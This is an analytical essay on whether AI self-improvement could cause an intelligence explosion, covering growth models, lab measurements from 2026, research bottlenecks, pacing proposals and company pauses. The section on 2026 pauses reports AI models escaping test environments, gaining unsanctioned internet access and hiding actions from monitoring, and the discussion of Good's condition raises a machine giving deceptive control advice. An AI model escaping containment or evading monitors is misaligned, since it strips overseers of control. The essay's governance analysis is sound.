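According to a popular claim, human knowledge doubled every century until 1900, now doubles every 13 months, and will soon double every 12 hours. Many writers take it from *Knowledge Doubling Every 12 Months, Soon to be Every 12 Hours* (2013), a web article by David Russell Schilling, who credits the inventor Buckminster Fuller with the early figures and IBM with the 12-hour figure. The 12-hour figure most likely comes from *The Toxic Terabyte* (2006), an IBM white paper about data storage, which projected that the world's "information base" would double every 11 hours by 2010.

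That was a forecast about stored data, including videos, emails and backup copies, and it was badly wrong. Around 2011 the research firm IDC estimated that the world's data doubled about every two years. Doubling every 12 hours couldn't last anyway. Starting from a trillion gigabytes, roughly what the world had in 2010, it would produce more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe in little more than three months.

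In *Challenges and Opportunities Facing Medical Education*, Peter Densen (2011) put the doubling time of medical knowledge at 50 years in 1950 and 3.5 years in 2010, and projected 73 days for 2020. But PubMed, the main database of medical papers, grows by only about 5% a year, which doubles it in about 14 years.

In *Growth Rates of Modern Science* (2021), Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz found that the number of publications across all fields of science had grown by an average of 4.1% a year since the 17th century, doubling about every 17 years, though growth was faster in some periods than in others. This growth is impressive, but far slower than a doubling every few months.

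The number of papers is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because two teams may publish the same finding and some findings are false. Staša Milojević (2015) counted the distinct concepts in the titles of scientific papers and found that the range of ideas had grown much more slowly than the number of papers, closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

### The growth equation

A simple equation separates growth that speeds up from growth that doesn't:

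dX/dt = gX^φ

X is the stock of knowledge, or of anything else that helps to produce more of itself. The constant g sets the pace, and φ measures how much the existing stock helps. If φ is 0, the existing stock doesn't help, and X grows by the same amount every year. The table starts with X = 1 and g = 0.05 a year, so growth begins at 5% a year in every row.

| φ | X after 20 years | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 4 | Years to reach 8 | Years to reach 16 |
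|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 16.6 | 40 | 73 | 120 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 13.9 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 55.5 |
| 2 | Infinite | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 |

With φ at 0.5, knowledge grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With φ at 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about 14 years. With φ at 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last (10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on). These times add up to 20 years, so knowledge grows without limit within that time, which is called a finite-time singularity.

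For any φ other than 1, the solution is X = [1 + (1 − φ)gt]^(1/(1 − φ)). If φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite after 1/((φ − 1)g) years. With φ at 1.1, that takes 200 years, and after the first 20 years X is 2.87, only slightly more than on the exponential path. Two decades of good data might not be enough to tell the two paths apart.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes an argument from Yudkowsky that has the same form as the last row. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. Once they match humans, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and speed becomes infinite after four years in total.

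No real process could follow such a curve to the end. In the table's last row, the 20th doubling would take about ten minutes, and the 33rd would take less time than light needs to circle the Earth. Improvements also take time to become useful. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore includes a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results, as well as the growing difficulty of making the next improvement. If the rate of growth depends on what X was a month ago, or after any other fixed delay, however short, X is finite at every date, although it may still grow faster than any exponential.

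So the infinity is no reason to expect transcendence. Its impossibility doesn't rule transcendence out either, because a process could follow the curve for ten doublings, becoming about a thousand times as powerful, before slowing down.

### A curve that was due to end in November 2026

The human population has already grown along something like the φ = 2 curve. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained this with two assumptions. The first is that more people have more ideas, which everyone can then use, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. The second is that the food supply limits the population, so better technology allows more people to live. Together, they make the population's growth *rate* proportional to its size, which is the φ = 2 equation.

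The model fits the long record of population growth surprisingly well. Kremer found that growth generally sped up as the population rose, from prehistory until the 1960s. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the Old World, which had the most people, also had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

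In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a similar curve to population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, and they put that date in the title of their paper in *Science*. The world's population on that day was about 8.3 billion. Population growth peaked at more than 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%.

Better technology stopped leading to more inventors because richer people chose to have fewer children, not because people ran out of food or ideas. AI could restore this link. A company that earns more from better AI can buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them, without waiting the 20 years a person takes to grow up.

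### Three loops in AI research

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could help make better AI. The last column gives the paper's odds that each loop would keep speeding up by itself once machines did all the work in it.

| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve training methods, data and other software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
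| Chip technology | Design better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to produce a large stock of new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Mine the materials, then build and run the factories with robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

They expect AI to take over software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip design is harder because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and chip production needs advanced robots. Chip production is the slowest loop but the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, and improvements in their design would speed this up further. With all three loops running, the odds of acceleration rise to about 90%. These estimates are judgements and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

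Whether a feedback loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, which Davidson and colleagues measure as the number of times output doubles when research input doubles once. Progress accelerates if that number is above 1. For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

This number, r, determines φ if AI does all the research and software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. In that case, φ = 2 − 1/r. An r of 1.2 gives a φ of about 1.17, and the range for φ runs from −0.5 to 1.7. At the low end, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before. At the high end, it takes about 40% less time. The evidence on the most important number in the argument is therefore compatible with both progress that slows down and an explosion.

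Even under the central estimate, progress isn't sudden at first. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before, so if the first takes six months, the doubling time falls to three months after six doublings, a 64-fold improvement. From then on, each doubling would take less time than training a new model does now, so progress would be slower than the estimate implies unless developers shortened training or found enough improvements that don't require it.

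Physical limits are further off. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software alone could multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about ten trillion before reaching those limits. By recent standards, this would bring about four jumps in ability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### What the companies measured in 2026

AI companies published a good deal about their own research in 2026. These are some of the clearest changes:

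| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Code that a typical Anthropic engineer adds per day | The 2024 level | 8 times as much (spring 2026) |
| Claude's speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| OpenAI agents' success at tasks that take people four to eight hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

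The first figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. One copy of Claude then studied how staff did them, and another rated how automated they were. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and a share of tasks doesn't measure speed.

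The next two rows come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. It warns that the figure of eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let people produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement by taking 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and asking Claude what it would have done next. By April, another copy of Claude rated the model's choice better than the human's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time.

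In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of labour for every workday of a human researcher. In more than half of the agents' successes at four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had to step in at least once. In an update with data to October, agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

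The nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Its 11-week assessment, published in November, used confidential data. According to Știrile ProTV, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public, and that it redacted what METR called the most useful evidence.

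If the estimate is right, AI is already speeding up its own development considerably, but progress that is twice as fast isn't necessarily an explosion. In the growth equation, a higher g also makes progress faster, yet growth never becomes explosive if φ is 1 or below. Whether AI progress becomes explosive depends on whether this speed-up causes another at least as large.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

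In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any increase in human researchers or computing power. Their condition is that φ be greater than 1. They call φ a total elasticity and divide it into two parts: the effect of past progress on the difficulty of further progress, and the feedback loop in which better algorithms make more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms.

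They express the threshold in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to at least double effective research, an increase of about 15% per point.

The best available estimate is that productivity rose about 9% per point. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's best public models gained 16 points, and its staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points to meet the threshold.

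This is only limited reassurance, because the threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year. They also list a newer estimate, covering more than the first stage of training, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But OpenAI's use of computing power for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the model assumes, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point.

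A note published by METR (2026) concludes that nobody can rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys experiments with systems that improve themselves. Some of these systems keep useful changes, and a few get better at finding them, but none has reliably accelerated.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how progress could accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. AI could also become extremely good at research with a clear score, such as making a program run faster, while improving slowly at work that is hard to grade. Software research would then advance much faster than most of what people mean by capability.

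### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence against runaway growth is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared research effort with results in farming, medicine, computer chips and the whole American economy. Doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so research effort has had to double over each of those periods to keep growth steady.

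This is strong evidence that the growth of knowledge doesn't accelerate by itself if the number of researchers stays the same, but weaker evidence against an explosion driven by AI. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little more than four doublings, and chip density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades, so each doubling of input produced about five doublings of output. That is close to the figure behind Davidson and colleagues' optimism about chips. If those gains had created proportionally more researchers, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. But part of the input was laboratories and equipment, which AI researchers would also need.

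In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a long period of accelerating growth in intelligence would be so unusual that defenders of the hypothesis need very good evidence for it, and that they haven't produced it. He objects that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical resources run out. He adds that computing power has to grow exponentially to produce only steady gains in areas such as chess and weather forecasting.

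His demand for better evidence is reasonable, but his last objection depends on how one measures the gains. A chess program that gains 400 Elo points every ten years improves linearly on the Elo scale, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten each decade. Hutter makes the opposite point with an imaginary chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 towards a perfect 1. If one measures its intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same program reaches infinity. Neither scale measures how much the improvement would matter. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how much more research a better model gets done.

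Experiments with AI agents show that returns diminish quickly. Claude's 52-fold speed-up started from code that nobody had optimised much, and a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. METR tried a harder version with a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. They had already made training 33 times as fast, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. Six AI models started from a recent record and could spend up to $10,000 each. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions.

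Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots that help in an orchard but so far reach only the low-hanging fruit. If the robots don't grow taller, they bring in one large harvest and then very little. In October, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is only one comparison, and newer models may well do better, but an explosion would depend most on this kind of work, inventing new methods.

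### Waiting for experiments

Researchers also have to test their ideas, and greater intelligence may not make the tests run faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and about 10% to train the models it released. If the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold but the computing power for experiments did not, most of them would have to wait to run theirs. They could choose their experiments more carefully, but nobody knows how much that would help. One study of how far extra researchers can replace computing power found no clear answer.

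Better algorithms may also need bigger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues give as an example, better algorithms stop raising capability once they outgrow the available computers, until the computers grow too. Developers have increased the computing power they use to train leading models four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Another decade at that rate would multiply it more than three million times, which would probably cost more than the world could afford.

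The writer Kevin Kelly has a broader objection. In essays from 2008 and 2017, he criticises "thinkism", the mistake of supposing that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Kelly argues that a superintelligence could read every paper on ageing and still not know how to stop it, because the papers don't contain the answer. Somebody has to try treatments on cells, animals and people, and testing whether a drug adds ten years to people's lives takes a long time, however clever the trial's designer is.

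Better thinking can replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicts protein shapes that once took months or years of laboratory work to find. But it learned from about 170,000 shapes found by experiment, so it also supports Kelly's objection. That objection is strongest in medicine and weakest in software, where an experiment means running a program. This is another reason to expect any explosion to start in software, and to doubt that the rest of the world would change as fast.

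Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what fast progress with such limits might look like. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects it to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Most cancers and infectious diseases might disappear, and people might live twice as long.

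Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days. He lists what would hold it back: slow experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and people's habits, and the laws of physics. He proposes that economists study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. *When AI builds itself*, from the company he runs, makes the same point using elections as an example, since more intelligence can't make an election happen sooner than a constitution dictates.

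A tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary, but it would not be sudden transcendence, because knowledge and capability would grow faster without exceeding human understanding. Patients would know that their cancer had gone, and biologists could probably learn why. Amodei has an interest in a future in which his company's product is immensely valuable and still manageable. But his list of obstacles is good, and anyone who predicts a change within days has to explain how an AI would get around them.

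### Would anyone notice?

Hutter suggests that an explosion might be invisible both from inside and from outside. He imagines a society of minds living in a simulated world on ever faster computers. If the minds and their surroundings speed up equally, the only change for them is that the world outside the computer seems to slow down. If the computers' owners instead use the extra power to run more minds, each mind is no cleverer than before.

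People outside would notice that something was happening, but soon couldn't tell what. For a while they could record the activity and study it in slow motion, falling further behind all the time. Eventually they might see only noise, since perfectly compressed data looks random to anyone without the key. Hutter's minds live in a closed world, whereas real AI systems would presumably do visible things, such as curing diseases or building factories. So his argument shows that intelligence could explode unnoticed, but not that people would fail to notice a transformed world.

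Hutter also doubts that intelligence can increase without limit above the human level. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, because the best strategy is easy to find. Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their mathematical version of this measure has a highest possible score. Hutter doubts that humans are close to it but says he can't rule it out. If they were, machines could still surpass people without becoming incomprehensible to them.

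An early sign of trouble might be that people can't keep up with work they are able to understand. Anthropic's engineers now merge so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. One employee described days when everything broke and they realized how little they had understood of their own recent work. The problem is volume, since each piece of code still makes sense to an engineer who takes the time to read it.

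The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and memory. Vinge's comparison with a dog, which no amount of extra time would help, implies the opposite. No evidence settles this yet, because no machine has produced an idea that people have studied for years and found to be beyond them. Even if Deutsch is right, people could still lose track of what was happening. If machines did a century's worth of research every year and people could study it only at the old pace, people would be 99 years behind after one year and 990 after ten.

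## What people could still decide if the change is sudden

People who fell a century behind the machines' research every year would find it hard to intervene in what the machines did. Many writers therefore conclude that people would have to make all the important choices before a sudden change began. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Once AI systems do the research and act on the results, events move at the speed of machines.
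2. Legislatures, courts and regulators move at the speed of people.
3. If the gap is large enough, the change can be over before any institution responds.
4. The result then depends on the goals the machines already have and the safeguards people have already built.
5. People can therefore affect the result only beforehand.

### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force about 39 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI that the first draft lacked. At ten times today's pace, a law that took as long would enter into force after more than 32 years' worth of progress, as if it had been drafted for the computers of 1992 and entered into force in 2024.

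Some laws can pass within days. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. If progress were ten times faster than today, those six days would bring only as much of it as two months do now. But officials could move that fast partly because they had already drafted a similar bill for an influenza pandemic, which supports the argument for deciding things beforehand.

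Stopping something is also quicker than working out how to regulate it. A company can halt a training run the same day if somebody notices a problem and the system doesn't resist. So the second premise mostly holds for new rules but is too pessimistic about orders to stop.

Before a sudden change begins, people could require machines to stop at certain points and wait for human approval. If the machines complied, people would keep making decisions during the change. Whether to require these stops may therefore be the most important decision to make in advance.

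### Good's condition

I. J. Good claimed that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, but only if "the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Under this condition, the builders can switch the machine on without knowing how to control it, because they can ask it how. But a machine trying to escape control could also give convincing instructions, so it has to be fairly docile already before anyone can trust its advice on keeping it docile.

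Even an honest answer might not be enough, because people can't follow instructions they don't understand. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes a November 2026 warning from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that even perfectly aligned AI might be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

AI companies now rely on a version of Good's idea when they plan to use AI to speed up research on making later AI safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls these plans "nebulous". The plans require each generation of machines to make the next one at least as trustworthy. Ten such handovers in a row succeed about 90% of the time if each has a 99% chance of success, but only about 35% of the time if each has a 90% chance. The odds might improve along the way, since a trustworthy machine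 could be better at this work than its human predecessors, but the first handover depends on what people have done.

Good later became much gloomier. In notes from 1998, which Barrat published in *Our Final Invention*, he wrote that where his paper's opening sentence referred to the "survival" of man, he suspected the word should be "extinction". He thought people could not prevent machines from taking over because of international competition.

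### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the third step on a blog in 2008. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, both expected very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky thought it would be sudden and local, with one AI improving itself far beyond everything else, while Hanson expected a more gradual process spread over many actors.

Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough to take a project from unimpressive to overwhelming. Hanson thought capability consists mostly of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which no single project could produce faster than the rest of the world combined. He expected projects to buy from one another and copy one another's successes. He pointed out that farming and industry had each sped up economic growth enormously without letting one village or factory take over the world.

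If Hanson is right, people can see early systems go wrong and correct later ones, while rival systems keep one another in check. The AI industry of 2026 looks more like what he describes. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But leads matter more as progress speeds up. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the current rate.

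If growth is spread over many actors, as Hanson expects, one machine is less likely to seize everything, but that doesn't by itself give legislatures time to react. In his economy of copied minds, output might double about every month. If nothing slowed it down, it would double 39 times in the time it takes to pass a law like the AI Act. Many actors are also harder to stop than one, because they would all have to agree to stop.

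Gradual and sudden change can also be combined. According to AISafety.info, the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts a slow takeoff but still thinks an intelligence explosion very likely. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements made by people may produce large enough leaps before self-improvement starts. A slow beginning would give people time to make choices if they recognised that the change had begun.

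### The calls for pacing in 2026

The other reply to the argument is that people can slow the process down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. They warned that the world lacks these tools and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

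In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, using a car to explain the difference between a pause and pacing. Eth says a pause means braking, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least not without a way to turn it off.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

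President Trump dismissed the push for AI regulation, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China that America has to win. China called the US AI companies' pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

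Trump's tone towards Anthropic had softened by 20 November, when he praised Amodei and the company's stock market debut. In those remarks, quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Bigger Than Industrial Revolution'* (2026), he worried that slow approvals for data centres would drive AI developers abroad.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. He wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity,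 a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Language models already predict text better than people do, so perplexity can rank models but is a poor measure of how far a model has surpassed people.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small competitors can't. Any such law would favour big companies unless it exempted small models, and the companies asking for it would benefit. Their interest is a reason to check the details, but it doesn't show that they invented the risk. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made a safety law more likely, so the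 government's refusal may not last.

### Would a speed limit work?

Amodei's speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. In Yudkowsky's example, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The sixth to tenth doublings together take about 44 days. A 90-day wait after each of them would stretch that to more than 16 months and limit later doublings to about four a year.

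So a simple waiting rule could make an explosion much slower, if everybody obeyed it and each doubling needed a new model. People would still have little time compared with how long it takes to make laws. The AI Act took 39 months, which is enough for 13 such waits and so 13 doublings, an increase of more than 8,000-fold.

### What the pauses showed

Companies also slowed some of their own work in 2026:

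| Company | What it held back | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some of its frontier training | Announced on 18 August | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Better security and alignment; no incident |

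*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the first of these. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the second.

These pauses show that a company can stop despite competition. People at OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause although no law required it, and Anthropic did so without an accident. Even a short pause can be useful. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards,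 but they hadn't verified this.

The pauses don't show that AI development slowed overall, since a rival can keep training while one company waits. OpenAI complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Anthropic's pause was also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research continued, though the company was moving more than a hundred employees to areas such as safety and security.

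Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its author believes something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue.

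A pause lasting weeks is also poor evidence of how a pause lasting years would go. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to stop AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail.

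Pausing would also set a company back further as progress sped up. A company that stops for six weeks today falls six weeks behind. At ten times today's pace, the same pause would cause it to miss what now takes about 14 months of progress. Companies that could wait in 2026 might be unable to when waiting mattered most, which is a good reason to agree on rules before then.

### A rapture for nerds

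Some critics think sudden transcendence is a religious idea in disguise. A higher power arrives, the old world ends, and in many versions people escape death. The novelist Ken MacLeod called this "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief of some Christians that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind.

The religion scholar Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world is about to give way to a perfect one and its inhabitants receive purified bodies. In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the hope of living forever as software with religious hopes of an afterlife. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier wrote in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) that nobody living could ever verify either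 the Rapture or the Singularity.

The resemblance is real, but an idea's origin doesn't decide whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Evidence settled the matter for most of them, above all the faint microwave radiation that astronomers reported in 1965.

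Religious motives could still be a reason to trust believers less. If people predict the singularity because they are afraid of dying, their dates should tend to fall just within their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked this in 2012 with a collection of predictions about human-level AI and found no such pattern. But they found that many forecasters put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were writing, which shows little sign of expertise.

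The comparison with the Rapture also fits Kurzweil much better than it fits the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They worried about losing control of AI and wanted a way to delay it, whereas nobody expects a government to be able to delay the Rapture.

Part of the objection, about the word "inevitable", is still fair. Sandberg warned that people who treat the singularity as destiny tend to feel helpless. Believing that the change is inevitable can also help bring it about. Suppose ten companies would each agree to stop if the others did, but all think the change will come regardless. None proposes an agreement, so the change comes and seems to confirm their belief.

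Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. His company, Anthropic, likewise says that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable", according to Scientific American, which also quotes a mathematician who doubts that Anthropic really wants to slow down. Yet Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the worry about authoritarian states as being about America pausing alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. The request is reasonable, because the feasibility of a joint pause depends on what people will agree to, and they are less likely to agree to one that the head of a leading company has already ruled out.

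### The five questions

The answers for sudden transcendence depend on whether anything can slow it down:

| Question | If the change outruns every response | If people can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses to begin? | A few companies and the governments that let them | The same companies, within limits that laws or treaties set |
| Who can steer during the change? | Nobody, except through goals and safeguards set beforehand | Regulators and developers, whenever the next step has to wait for approval |
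| Who has authority afterwards? | The machines, unless their builders made them defer to people | People, as long as the machines still defer to them |
| Who can leave or reverse it? | Probably nobody | People can stop between steps, but perhaps not after the last one |
| Who counts as "we"? | The few who set the goals, choosing for everyone else | Potentially everyone whose government takes part |

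The second column is better for people, but even there, human authority would be weak by the end. Sudden transcendence by definition leads to a condition that earlier humans can't follow. Even if machines faithfully asked for permission, people would be asked to approve things they couldn't judge, like the residents of the advised city after a few decades. To keep real authority, people would have to stop the process while they still understood what they were approving, or become able to understand more.

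## Whether the three scenarios are rivals, stages or mixtures

The table sets the answers to the five questions side by side.

| Question | Integration | Machine-run abundance | Sudden transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses to begin? | The first people to merge, then others under pressure | Voters, owners or builders; in a drift, nobody | A few companies and the governments that let them |
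| Who can steer during the change? | Merged people, and whoever updates their machine parts | The public, owners or builders | Nobody, unless the machines have to wait for approval |
| Who has authority afterwards? | Whoever can alter the machine parts | The public, the owners or the machines | The machines, unless they defer to people |
| Who can leave or reverse it? | Early users; later ones perhaps not | The public, while enough people can run the essentials | Probably nobody, after the last step |
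| Who counts as "we"? | Those who merge and keep their aims | Anything from everyone with a vote to the owners alone | Those who set the machines' goals |

### Where the scenarios exclude one another

A person can't both merge with a machine and stay separate from it, but a society can include people who do either. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects many people to go on living much as they do now and some to "plug in". Integration and machine-run abundance can therefore coexist in a society unless everyone merges or nobody does.

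The two groups would still have to deal with each other. In a 1998 exchange about the singularity, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected most of humanity to take no part, and thought those who went ahead would still rely on the rest for physical support. Vinge replied that those who went ahead would probably soon have their own infrastructure. The people who stayed behind could bargain if their support was needed, but would otherwise have little to offer.

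A superhuman mind can also include people to varying degrees. Vinge imagined a mind with extraordinarily good intuition whose conscious, deciding part was not much deeper than a human's, and that part could be a person. The science-fiction writer David Brin disliked the idea of everyone dissolving into one great mind, but in his novel *Earth* he tried a version in which people stay individuals while contributing to a planetary consciousness. How much control they keep would depend on whether they could withdraw.

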